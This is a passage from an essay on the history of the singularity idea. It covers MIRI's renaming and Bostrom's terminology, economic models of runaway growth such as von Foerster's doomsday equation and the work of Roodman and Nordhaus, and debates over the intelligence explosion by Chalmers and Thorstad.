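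Yudkowsky ended his list by calling "Singularity" a "suitcase word" with many incompatible meanings, and said he had stopped using it. On his website, he tells readers to "forget the word", because it had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began and has since acquired "unsavory connotations". He adds that the kind of singularity he worked on has little to do with Moore's law.

### How the Institute lost its name

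Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded, opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley to prepare leaders for accelerating change. It taught people how to use fast-moving technologies, while the Singularity Institute, in the same part of California, worked on the problem of controlling a superhuman machine. Explaining the Future contrasts the university's broad use of the word "singularity" with the institute's narrow definition.

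Academic writers were also dividing up the concept. Springer's volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, appeared in 2012 and 2013. It covers the intelligence explosion, transhumanism and whole brain emulation, and prints critical commentary alongside the essays. As the plural title suggests, the editors kept the word "singularity" but treated it as the name of several conjectures that researchers could assess separately.

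In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit, the Institute's public conference about the singularity, and the Institute agreed to change its name. Luke Muehlhauser, then its director, told supporters in the newsletter that the Institute had spent twelve years largely on "movement-building", through the Summit and other programmes. He said its community was now large enough to supply qualified researchers, so it would spend a much larger share of its money on research. Most of the proceeds from the sale would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team" to do technical work on safety.

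On 30 January 2013 the organisation announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. MIRI (2013) gave several reasons.

- The agreement with Singularity University required a new name, to avoid confusion between the two brands.
- In its market research, researchers said that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan".
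- They also warned that an organisation's activities may change, so its name should be general, like those of most university departments.
- The new name was easy to spell and pronounce, and it reflected the move towards technical research.

The name had to change because of the agreement, but that doesn't account for the choice of the new one. The researchers' answers are a better guide to that choice, because the Institute wanted to hire mathematicians and computer scientists, and a name that sounded partisan could put them off. When the new website opened in February, MIRI (2013) again attributed the redesign to its shift away from movement-building.

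When MIRI removed the word "singularity" from its name, it announced that its mission "remains the same", which was "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The phrase "creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" is almost exactly the Institute's old definition of the singularity. The announcement does not mention the word's many meanings or suggest that the staff had changed their forecast.

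The organisation's purpose had partly changed since 2000. The founders had set out to create a Friendly AI, whereas the 2013 mission left open who would create the superhuman mind, so the organisation could do useful work even if it never built anything itself.

### Bostrom's new vocabulary

Bostrom had moved towards academic respectability much earlier. In 1997 or 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which Khatchadourian describes as less libertarian and more academic than the Extropy Institute. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin. He soon hired two fellow Extropians, Sandberg and Drexler, as Ough (2025) notes in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the institute's history. He also wrote with Yudkowsky, who had until then worked outside academia.

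Academic pressure would have given Oxford researchers a motive to avoid the word "singularity", although Sandberg does not say that it led anyone to do so. He recalls that in the early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides its director, and that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise as scholarship. The first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers also wrote about "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", terms that grouped AI with asteroids and nuclear war rather than with immortality and space colonies.

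The institute turned to AI through a book that Bostrom began writing in 2009. The book was about existential risks in general, but its chapter on AI grew until it became a separate work. Bostrom circulated an early manuscript at the January 2011 conference where Hassabis spoke, and published the book in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom explains on the opening pages of *Superintelligence* why he avoids the word "singularity". He writes that people had used it confusedly in many different senses, and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more precise terms for clarity.

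A definition could have cleared up the confusion. David Chalmers had kept the word in the title of his 2010 paper and explained which meaning he intended. Bostrom had also tried to clarify the word in 1997 by proposing a separate term for the limit of prediction. But a definition does much less to change connotations. A reader who associates the word with a promised paradise will probably still do so after reading a definition, which would be especially unhelpful in a book warning that the event might destroy humanity.

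The most important reason is that the word's other meanings are irrelevant to Bostrom's argument. He begins with the long history of economic growth, including Hanson's doubling times, but places little weight on the pattern. He writes that the book is not about "technological acceleration" or exponential growth, and that the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously doesn't depend on fitting curves to the past. His main argument would therefore hold even if world growth slowed.

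Despite his choice of words, Bostrom still linked superintelligence to fast change in the book. He named the intelligence explosion as the singularity-related idea that interested him, and that idea is partly about speed. He dropped the inference from past growth to future growth but kept Good's idea that machines could speed up their own improvement.

Some of Bostrom's readers went straight back to the word "singularity". Pacific Standard's review of his book was titled *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*. Ten years later, a retrospective in Quillette (2024) gave "singularity" as another name for superintelligence, alongside "strong AI" and artificial general intelligence. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum that grew out of a blog started by the Oxford institute, describes the term more carefully, as having a number of meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human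 intelligence. Dropping the word made Bostrom's argument clearer, but it did little to separate the two ideas for people who read about them in magazines.

### One movement or two?

The journalist Jon Evans traced the Extropians' influence in a seven-part history. In *Extropia's Children Redux* (2023), he describes their 1990s mailing list as the common origin of the rationalist community around LessWrong, effective altruism, cryptocurrency and modern thinking about AI risk. Personal connections support his claim about AI risk, since Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all came from the list and later worked together or at each other's events.

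But a common origin doesn't show that people still believe the same things. According to Evans, Bitcoin comes from the same list, and people can use it without expecting superintelligence. Much of the remaining history also comes from participants. Goertzel was a colleague and a rival of the people he describes, and Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

Goertzel's article argues most strongly for continuity. He says that nearly all the core ideas of *Superintelligence* had appeared earlier, or at about the same time, in Yudkowsky's writing, and that Bostrom expressed them in the style of an analytic philosopher. Khatchadourian similarly credits Bostrom more with bringing rigour to ideas from the margins of academic thought than with deep originality. On this view, the book presented the singularity movement's ideas in academic form. Goertzel may give Yudkowsky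 too much of the credit, since Bostrom was writing about superintelligence by 1998, two years before the Singularity Institute existed. But if Bostrom and Yudkowsky both developed the ideas through a long correspondence, that is also evidence of a single movement.

The Institute's definition of the singularity and MIRI's mission both refer to the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, so the change there was only in wording. But *Staring into the Singularity* gave a date of 2021, calculated from hardware trends, and Yudkowsky later held that the arrival of AI can't be predicted from a graph. The people who worked on AI risk were therefore one movement that changed its vocabulary and also abandoned one of its original arguments.

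Kurzweil and Singularity University were more like a second group that shared a conference with the first from 2006 to 2012. Unlike the first group, they argued from trends and aimed to help people benefit from change. The boundary was never sharp. Kurzweil appears among the members of the Extropians list, Emerson seems to have defended his book, and both groups relied on the conference for publicity. Still, the 2012 split followed the division between the two claims quite closely, with Singularity University taking the conference, the word "singularity" and the interest in acceleration, while MIRI kept its focus on superintelligence.

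Scholars of religion have also studied what the groups have in common. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, by Geraci and Robinson, introduces papers from a conference at a centre for the study of apocalyptic movements, including one by Beth Singler on hope and despair in AI apocalypticism and transhumanism. When these views are studied as apocalyptic beliefs, people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction can belong together, because both expect the present world to end. This may describe well how people feel about the future, but it can hide the difference between a forecast based on growth curves and one based on self-improving software.

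Horgan used a similar idea as an objection when he called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast empirical facts by psychoanalysing people. Some people will be escapist whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible, so their escapism is weak evidence either way. Yudkowsky was right, but he, Bostrom and Sandberg spent years on the same mailing list, so their shared expectation of superintelligence counts for less than it would if they had reached it separately. Their shared background is less of a reason to discount their disagreements. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that Yudkowsky and Sandberg met More and Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, in January 2026 to debate the future of AI again.

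## Could growth run away without superintelligence?

Researchers on AI risk kept the idea of superintelligence but dropped most of the arguments based on growth curves. Demographers, physicists and economists have studied such curves since at least 1960, and hardly any of their models include a superhuman mind. Those models offer a way to test whether runaway change must come through superintelligence or end in it.

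### The growth equation

Many models of runaway growth are versions of a single equation, which Sandberg uses to compare them:

X' = gX^φ

X is the size of whatever is growing, such as knowledge, population or output. X' is the amount it gains each year, and g is a positive constant. Dividing X' by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ − 1), so the exponent φ (phi) determines whether that rate rises, falls or stays constant as X grows.

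- If φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as X gets larger. X still grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If φ equals 1, the growth rate is constant. This is exponential growth, which is finite at every date.
- If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises as X gets larger. The doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and X reaches infinity at a definite date. This is a finite-time singularity.

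Each doubling takes 2^(1 − φ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 40 years.

| φ | First four doublings, in years | Time until X reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40, 57, 80, 113 | Never |
| 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | Never |
| 1.1 | 40, 37, 35, 32 | 597 years |
| 2 | 40, 20, 10, 5 | 80 years |

When φ is 2, the growth rate is proportional to size, so X doubles in half the time once it is twice as large. After 75 years, X has doubled four times and is 16 times its original size. It goes through all its other doublings in the next five years and reaches infinity. With an exponent of 1.1, X also reaches infinity, but only after six centuries, which would leave plenty of time for other forces to change the trend.

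Some economists reject any exponent other than 1. Sandberg describes a paper that rules out models in which knowledge becomes infinite in finite time or falls to zero at a definite date in the past. The first condition excludes exponents above 1 and the second excludes those below 1, which leaves only exponential growth. Sandberg replies that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time. It might describe two centuries of growth accurately and fail in the third.

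### The doomsday equation

The best-known forecast of this kind was about human population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the population would approach infinity on that date if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

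Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population down, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population might then be better at overcoming natural hazards and improving its living conditions, so its growth rate would rise with its size. They fitted a curve based on this assumption to 24 estimates of world population:

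N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The curve corresponds to φ of about 2.01 in the growth equation, so each doubling takes almost exactly half as long as the last. Historical population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. According to the paper, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

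The exact day was partly a joke. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that it does match the formula, since 0.87 of the way through 2026 is the middle of November. But 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, and the estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in an interview in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026). Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. Luis Rocha, who knew him and discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he wanted people to limit population growth themselves instead of waiting for the planet's resources to do it. The paper recommended cutting the birth rate by about half.

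The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula, in billions | Estimated population, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |

By 2024 the formula gave more than nine times the actual population. Even if we move doomsday to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, and leave the rest of the formula unchanged, it still gives 23 billion people for 2024. On 13 November 2026 the actual population was about 8.3 billion, the same figure that *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) had given a month earlier.

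The trend broke in the 1960s, although the formula stayed close to the real population until about 1993. The formula requires a growth rate of 99% divided by the years left until doomsday, which comes to 1.7% in 1968, 2.7% in 1990 and 42% in 2024. The actual rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and later fell by half. (IBTimes UK puts the peak at 2.3% in 1963.) The population was therefore growing faster than the formula required in the 1960s and got ahead of the curve, which didn't catch up until the early 1990s.

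People began having fewer children. IBTimes UK lists better access to contraception, more education and employment for women, and the growth of cities among the causes. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended a cut of roughly that size and expected it to require a deliberate control mechanism, but much of it came from the choices of individual families.

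### What can replace a runaway curve

An equation that heads for infinity must stop holding at some point, but we cannot tell from the equation what will happen instead. In the case of world population, growth slowed without a superhuman mind appearing or a catastrophe occurring.

Population had probably fallen short of an extrapolated trend before. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) summarises an essay for *Science* in which the economist Javier Birchenall looks back at the paper. He argues that someone in 200 BCE who extended the Neolithic trend would have expected today's population by the year 1000. A curve can therefore fit one era's growth well and still be a poor guide to the next.

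Collapse is another possibility. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which wealth and innovation grow proportionally faster than population. A city spends some of its resources on maintaining what it has and the rest on expanding. The equation reaches infinity, but its authors expect resources to run short first, after which the city shrinks. A major innovation can postpone the crisis by raising the resource limit. The city then grows faster and reaches the new limit sooner, so each innovation must follow more quickly than the last for growth to continue.

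A third possibility is a new regime, in which a different process takes over with its own rate of growth, as industry took over from farming. Superintelligence would be one such regime, but so would an economy run by large numbers of machines with ordinary human abilities. Someone may reasonably expect a major change before 2047 because a curve heads for infinity in that year, but they need a separate argument about machines to conclude that the change will be superintelligence.

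### Growth from ordinary minds

Later researchers extended the work on population to technology and output. The economist Michael Kremer published the most influential model in 1993. Sandberg sets out its equations, which rest on two assumptions.

1. Income per person stays at subsistence level. When technology improves and people can produce more food, the population grows until everyone is poor again.
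2. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the population, because more people have more ideas and one person's idea can help everyone.

More people produce better technology, and better technology supports more people. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, which is the case φ = 2. Kremer tested this against population estimates going back a million years and found that larger populations had grown faster for most of history.

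The people in Kremer's model never become more intelligent. A population of a billion grows faster than a population of a million only because it contains a thousand times as many possible inventors. If the model is right about the past, the acceleration of history so far required more people and better communication, but not greater intelligence.

Output can accelerate even faster than population. In *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), the surplus each person produces above subsistence rises in proportion to the population, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the total surplus. The model covers the years 1 to 1973, ending around the time population growth stopped following its earlier curve.

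In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette found that the growth of both population and the economy was consistent with a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. Their curves include oscillations that get faster as the date approaches, like those seen before some materials break. They also noted that population, capital and technology can produce an explosion together even if none of them would alone. They did not expect a literal infinity, and thought humanity might already have entered a transition to something else. The date deserves little confidence because the oscillations add parameters that make the curve easier to fit to any history, and because population had already stopped following the simpler curve by the time they wrote.

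Hanson (2000) described history as a sequence of exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. According to Sandberg, this fitted two million years of data better than a hyperbolic curve did. The growth rate is roughly constant within a mode but jumps about a hundredfold between modes, in less time than a single doubling took in the old mode. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the next jump should come during the twenty-first century. Growth never becomes infinite in this model. Its main weakness is that it predicts the next transition from only two earlier ones.

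David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, added chance to the single accelerating curve. He used estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, which rose from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Because events such as the Black Death can delay growth for a long time, he fitted a model in which random shocks affect everything that follows. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In the median simulation starting from 2019, output reached infinity in 2047, and the 95% range ran from 2031 to 2063. The chance of no explosion in the model was 1 in 10^69.

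That last figure assumes the model has the right structure, and Roodman's own checks suggest it doesn't. He fitted the model to the data before a given date, then checked where the next actual figure fell among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four figures since 1990 were all low. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

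The slow growth since 1990 is evidence against a single curve that should keep getting steeper, but not against Hanson's modes, because growth within a mode should be steady until the next jump. This makes his theory harder to refute and less useful for predicting a date.

Roodman shows why standard economic models so easily produce explosive growth. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If investment doubles the labour, capital and skills, output doubles. If technology doubles too, each set of inputs yields twice as much, and output is 4. Investment is now four times as large, so in the next generation it adds 4 units to each input, raising each from 2 to 6, and output is 36. A generation later each input is 42 and output is 1,764. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology and the workforce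 grow at fixed rates, regardless of how much the economy produces.

Roodman also added natural resources that growth uses up. In that simulation, output shot upwards, exhausted the resources and crashed. He concluded that the long-run tendency is towards instability, which could mean an explosion, a collapse or a mixture of the two. He considered AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

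### Workers that can be copied

Any model of this kind must explain why growth in the richest countries has not accelerated for about 150 years. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, offered an explanation in a report on whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year before 2100. For ten thousand years, higher output had led to more people as well as more tools and knowledge. That changed in the late nineteenth century with the demographic transition, in which families have fewer children as countries grow richer. Higher output no longer led to more workers, and without them the continued accumulation of capital and technology was not enough to speed up growth.

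New ideas seem to get harder to find, but growth can still explode if the number of researchers rises fast enough to compensate, as Davidson explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. Suppose a fixed number of researchers improve technology with φ = 0.5, so that each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. If better technology also increases the number of researchers in the same proportion, the exponent rises to 1.5, and each doubling takes 29% less time than the last.

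AI could restore the broken link, because a company that wants more machine workers can buy them. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000, including its share of buildings and equipment, and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owners reinvest all of this, the number of machines grows by 50% a year and doubles in less than two years, even if the machines never improve and none is better than a human worker at anything. This is ordinary exponential growth, with φ = 1, but well above the 30% threshold for explosive growth. If some of the machines do research that makes later machines cheaper or more productive, φ can rise above 1.

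The example depends heavily on the machine's price. If each machine cost $2 million, their number would grow by only 2.5% a year, slightly more slowly than the world economy grows now. The example also assumes that each machine will keep earning $50,000 a year as their number increases. In Hanson's model of machine intelligence, as Sandberg describes it, wages fall along with the price of computers once machines can substitute for people. Total output could still explode, but people without a share of the capital might become much poorer.

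Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30% a year. A machine could meet this definition without being more intelligent than a person.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for growth about ten times faster than today's. They found three main reasons to expect it. AI workers could bring back the increasing returns that existed before the demographic transition, their number could grow very quickly, and automating many tasks within a short time could raise output sharply. They then considered nine objections, including regulation, bottlenecks in production and the difficulty of making AI do what people want, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour,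 but that high confidence was not justified.

The objection about bottlenecks matters most for the role of superintelligence. If machines did 90% of the work in every product instantly and for free, but people still had to do the other 10%, output per person could rise at most tenfold. Spread over thirty years, that is growth of about 8% a year. Human-level AI could by definition do nearly all of the remaining work, unless laws or customers reserved it for people. But it would still need land, energy and raw materials, and have to wait for experiments, construction and permits.

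Superintelligence might ease these bottlenecks by finding designs that need fewer experiments or smaller amounts of scarce materials. Runaway growth would therefore require superintelligence if ordinary human ingenuity, even in almost unlimited quantity, could not get around them. Bostrom relied on a premise like this in 1998 when he denied that nanotechnology alone would bring a singularity. History offers evidence against the premise, because people with the same brains overcame the limits of hunting and then of farming. But those transitions took centuries or longer, and explosive growth would require solutions within years. Erdil and Besiroglu left open how much economic value superhuman abilities would add, and nobody has settled the question since.

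### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, looked for signs that such growth was approaching. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, examined two ways cheaper computing might speed up the whole economy.

Quiggin points out that growth might accelerate if demand for information goods is elastic enough that people spend a larger share of their income on them as prices fall.

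Growth might also accelerate if computers and other capital are good substitutes for workers. As computers get cheaper, companies use more of them, so capital takes over a growing part of production and its share of national income rises towards 100%. Growth then speeds up because capital can grow much faster than the workforce. But if computers mainly help workers with tasks that still need a person, the number of workers continues to limit growth.

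This reasoning gave Nordhaus several signs to look for:

- productivity growing faster and faster
- a rising share of income going to the owners of capital
- a rising amount of capital for each unit of output
- a rising share of computers and software in the capital stock

Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth in the United States, for example, was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had risen, but so slowly that a singularity would still be many decades away.

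The tests are useful for checking claims that a growth explosion has already begun. They are less useful as an early warning, because they measure how easily past machines could replace workers, and most of those machines could do only part of a job. A machine that could do the whole job might, within a few years, change how easily machines replace workers. In Hanson's model, human-level machines are at first too expensive to use, so the economy looks normal. Once they become cheaper than workers, the transition can take as little as a few years. Tests based on decades of data might show nothing unusual until the transition had started.

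The signs also need to appear together. A boom in data-centre construction would raise information technology's share of the capital stock even if the investment turned out to be wasted. Faster productivity growth would be much stronger evidence. Even if every test were positive, that would show only that machines were replacing workers and growth was speeding up, not that any machine was superintelligent.

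### Would superintelligence follow anyway?

A defender of the link between the two ideas can accept all this and reply that an economy of human-level machines would soon build superintelligence, because it would have enormous numbers of researchers, many of them working on improving AI.

Arithmetic supports this reply. If today's AI researchers would need a hundred years to build superintelligence, but machine researchers doubled the total effort every year, the work would take about six years. If the problem were a hundred times harder, it would take about thirteen. Research does not divide up this neatly, because some steps have to wait for others, but when the number of researchers grows this fast, even large differences in difficulty change the time needed surprisingly little.

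But by the same arithmetic, growth could run away first. If the economy doubled every year along with the research effort, it would be about 70 times its original size when superintelligence arrived after six years. Under the acceleration claim, the singularity would already have happened. Superintelligence would be one of its results, much as Kurzweil expects superhuman machines to appear on the way to his singularity in 2045. The reply therefore supports the claim that runaway growth would lead to superintelligence, but not that it requires superintelligence.

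Another reply is that the economy would itself be a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition in *Superintelligence* is more permissive than his 1998 one. It allows for a collective form, in which many smaller intellects together vastly outperform any present-day system across many general fields. A hundred billion human-level machines that shared their knowledge and worked closely together could plausibly qualify.

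A large population of human-level machines might amount to a superintelligence, depending on how well they worked together. A hundred billion machines that drove lorries and cleaned offices would transform the economy, but they would not be much better at mathematics than people are. If we counted any sufficiently productive economy as a superintelligence, the claim that runaway growth requires one would become true by definition.

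The reply is stronger if the machines think fast. A human-level machine that ran a thousand times faster than a person would be weakly superhuman by Vinge's standard, even on its own. Companies would have an obvious reason to speed up their machines, so an economy of human-level machines working at human speed might not last long.

Growth could run away for longer without superintelligence if something kept AI near the human level. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above that level, a possibility Good considered in 1962 but thought unlikely. Superhuman machines might be possible but too expensive to run. Or governments might permit billions of human-level AI workers and ban anything more capable, which could prevent superintelligence for as long as the ban held.

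## Could superintelligence arrive without a singularity?

"Singularity" here means the runaway change described in the acceleration claim. The usual argument that superintelligence would bring a singularity has two parts. A superhuman machine would speed up research, especially on AI, and the results would then transform the rest of the world. Either part could be wrong. Further progress might be so hard that even a superhuman researcher would move slowly, or AI might advance quickly in a few laboratories while hospitals, factories and governments changed at their usual pace.

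### Chalmers's argument

David Chalmers turned Good's few sentences into an explicit argument in *The Singularity*. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. He used "AI++" for a superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. People will build AI within centuries.
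2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries, or not much later.

Chalmers attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every step of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability does not count. If anything that prevents superintelligence counted as a defeater, the argument would show only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it.

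For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100.

The second premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He notes that ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but better sex does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is similarly limited, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better candidate because developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading systems come from machine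 learning, so this premise looks stronger now than in 2010.

The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. It relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the first machine. If each gain is instead half the previous one, intelligence soon levels off.

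Chalmers defended the thesis in a few lines. He wrote that a relatively small gap in design ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who would design nothing important. He thought the thesis was perhaps the most promising place to attack his argument, and was later mildly disappointed that none of his commentators in a special journal issue focused on it.

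The argument concludes that a superintelligence would exist, but it does not show that the wider world would change quickly. It also allows superintelligence to arrive slowly. If each of the 49 generations took three months, roughly the time Forethought gives for training a leading model, the series would take about twelve years. Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, so his definition allows a superintelligence that thinks slowly. A machine that took a month to answer each question and needed a power station to run might give superb answers but change the world only gradually.

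### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and most advocates of the singularity hypothesis expect faster growth. Chalmers's conclusion could therefore be true even if the singularity hypothesis is false.

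Thorstad argues that an extraordinary claim about growth needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Any part of the process that machines cannot speed up becomes a bottleneck. Chips are also approaching physical limits, with the smallest transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and building a new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

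Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

These are good reasons to expect growth to slow eventually, but not necessarily before machines far surpass people. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit of possible intelligence. If that limit is far above human intelligence, growth could slow as machines approach it and still produce a superintelligence.

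Moore's law also supports Thorstad's argument less than it first appears to. He points out that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so companies had to increase their effort eighteenfold to keep up the pace. That is about four doublings of effort. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. If computers had done the research, and twice the computing power had meant twice the research effort, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting harder to find.

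Thorstad could reply that doubling computing power does not double research effort, because performance rises so slowly with hardware. A defender could answer that more hardware can run more copies of the same AI, so research effort can grow in proportion even if no copy becomes more intelligent. This makes rapid research more plausible, but it is a weaker argument for superintelligence, because a large team of human-level researchers would still have to discover how to build it.

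Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is convincing. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that gains stay proportionate over dozens of generations. It also equates intelligence with design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and did not design computers.

He raises a similar objection to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom models the rate at which intelligence grows as the design effort that goes into a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. Bostrom supposed that a roughly constant effort might double a system's capacity every 18 months, in line with past progress in hardware and software. That would mean systems get easier to improve as they get better, and with AI supplying the effort, intelligence in his model becomes infinite within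 18 months. But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, so Bostrom's historical evidence does not support the model.

### An argument about two singularities

*Summary* (Harris, 2024) is a digest of Thorstad's paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI objected that standard economic models predict runaway growth even when returns to research diminish strongly, if output can buy AI workers that do most useful tasks. Thorstad replied that his paper was about the technological singularity, not the economic one. Matthew Barnett saw no distinction between the two, because economists generally believe that technological innovation is the main cause of long-term growth.

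Barnett was right that the two are connected, but Sevilla's models work with machines of ordinary human ability, while the hypothesis in Thorstad's paper is about machines far more intelligent than people, so each man could be right about his own subject. Riley Harris made a similar point when he asked whether the hypothesis meant that AI could do most useful tasks or that it could overpower all of humanity. Owen Cotton-Barratt put the singularity between these two, defining it as the economy growing tenfold within a decade. That is growth of about 26% a year, which would not require humans to lose control.

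A commenter, RobertM, objected that the argument about bottlenecks would also have ruled out superhuman chess and Go programs, which exist. These programs show that machines can far surpass people in some fields, but superhuman chess programs sped up little outside chess. RobertM also asked what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of the explosion itself. One answer is to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

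### How many doublings does a doubling of effort buy?

Researchers often use r for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Forethought says progress accelerates if doubling the inputs to a feedback loop more than doubles the output, so acceleration requires an r above 1.

If AI does all the research and the amount of hardware is fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling requires total research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Because twice as many researchers share that work, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. This is the growth equation for X again, with φ equal to 2 − 1/r.

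If r is 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last but 29% less time. If r is 0.5, each takes four times as much work and twice as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96 | About 18,000 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
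| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4 | 2.5 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. Forethought treats a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency, as equivalent to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

The values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the low, central and high estimates that Forethought cites from work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. Epoch's estimates for several areas of software range from 0.8 to 3.5. Both ranges include values above and below 1, and the central estimate is only slightly above 1, so Forethought gives software alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration.

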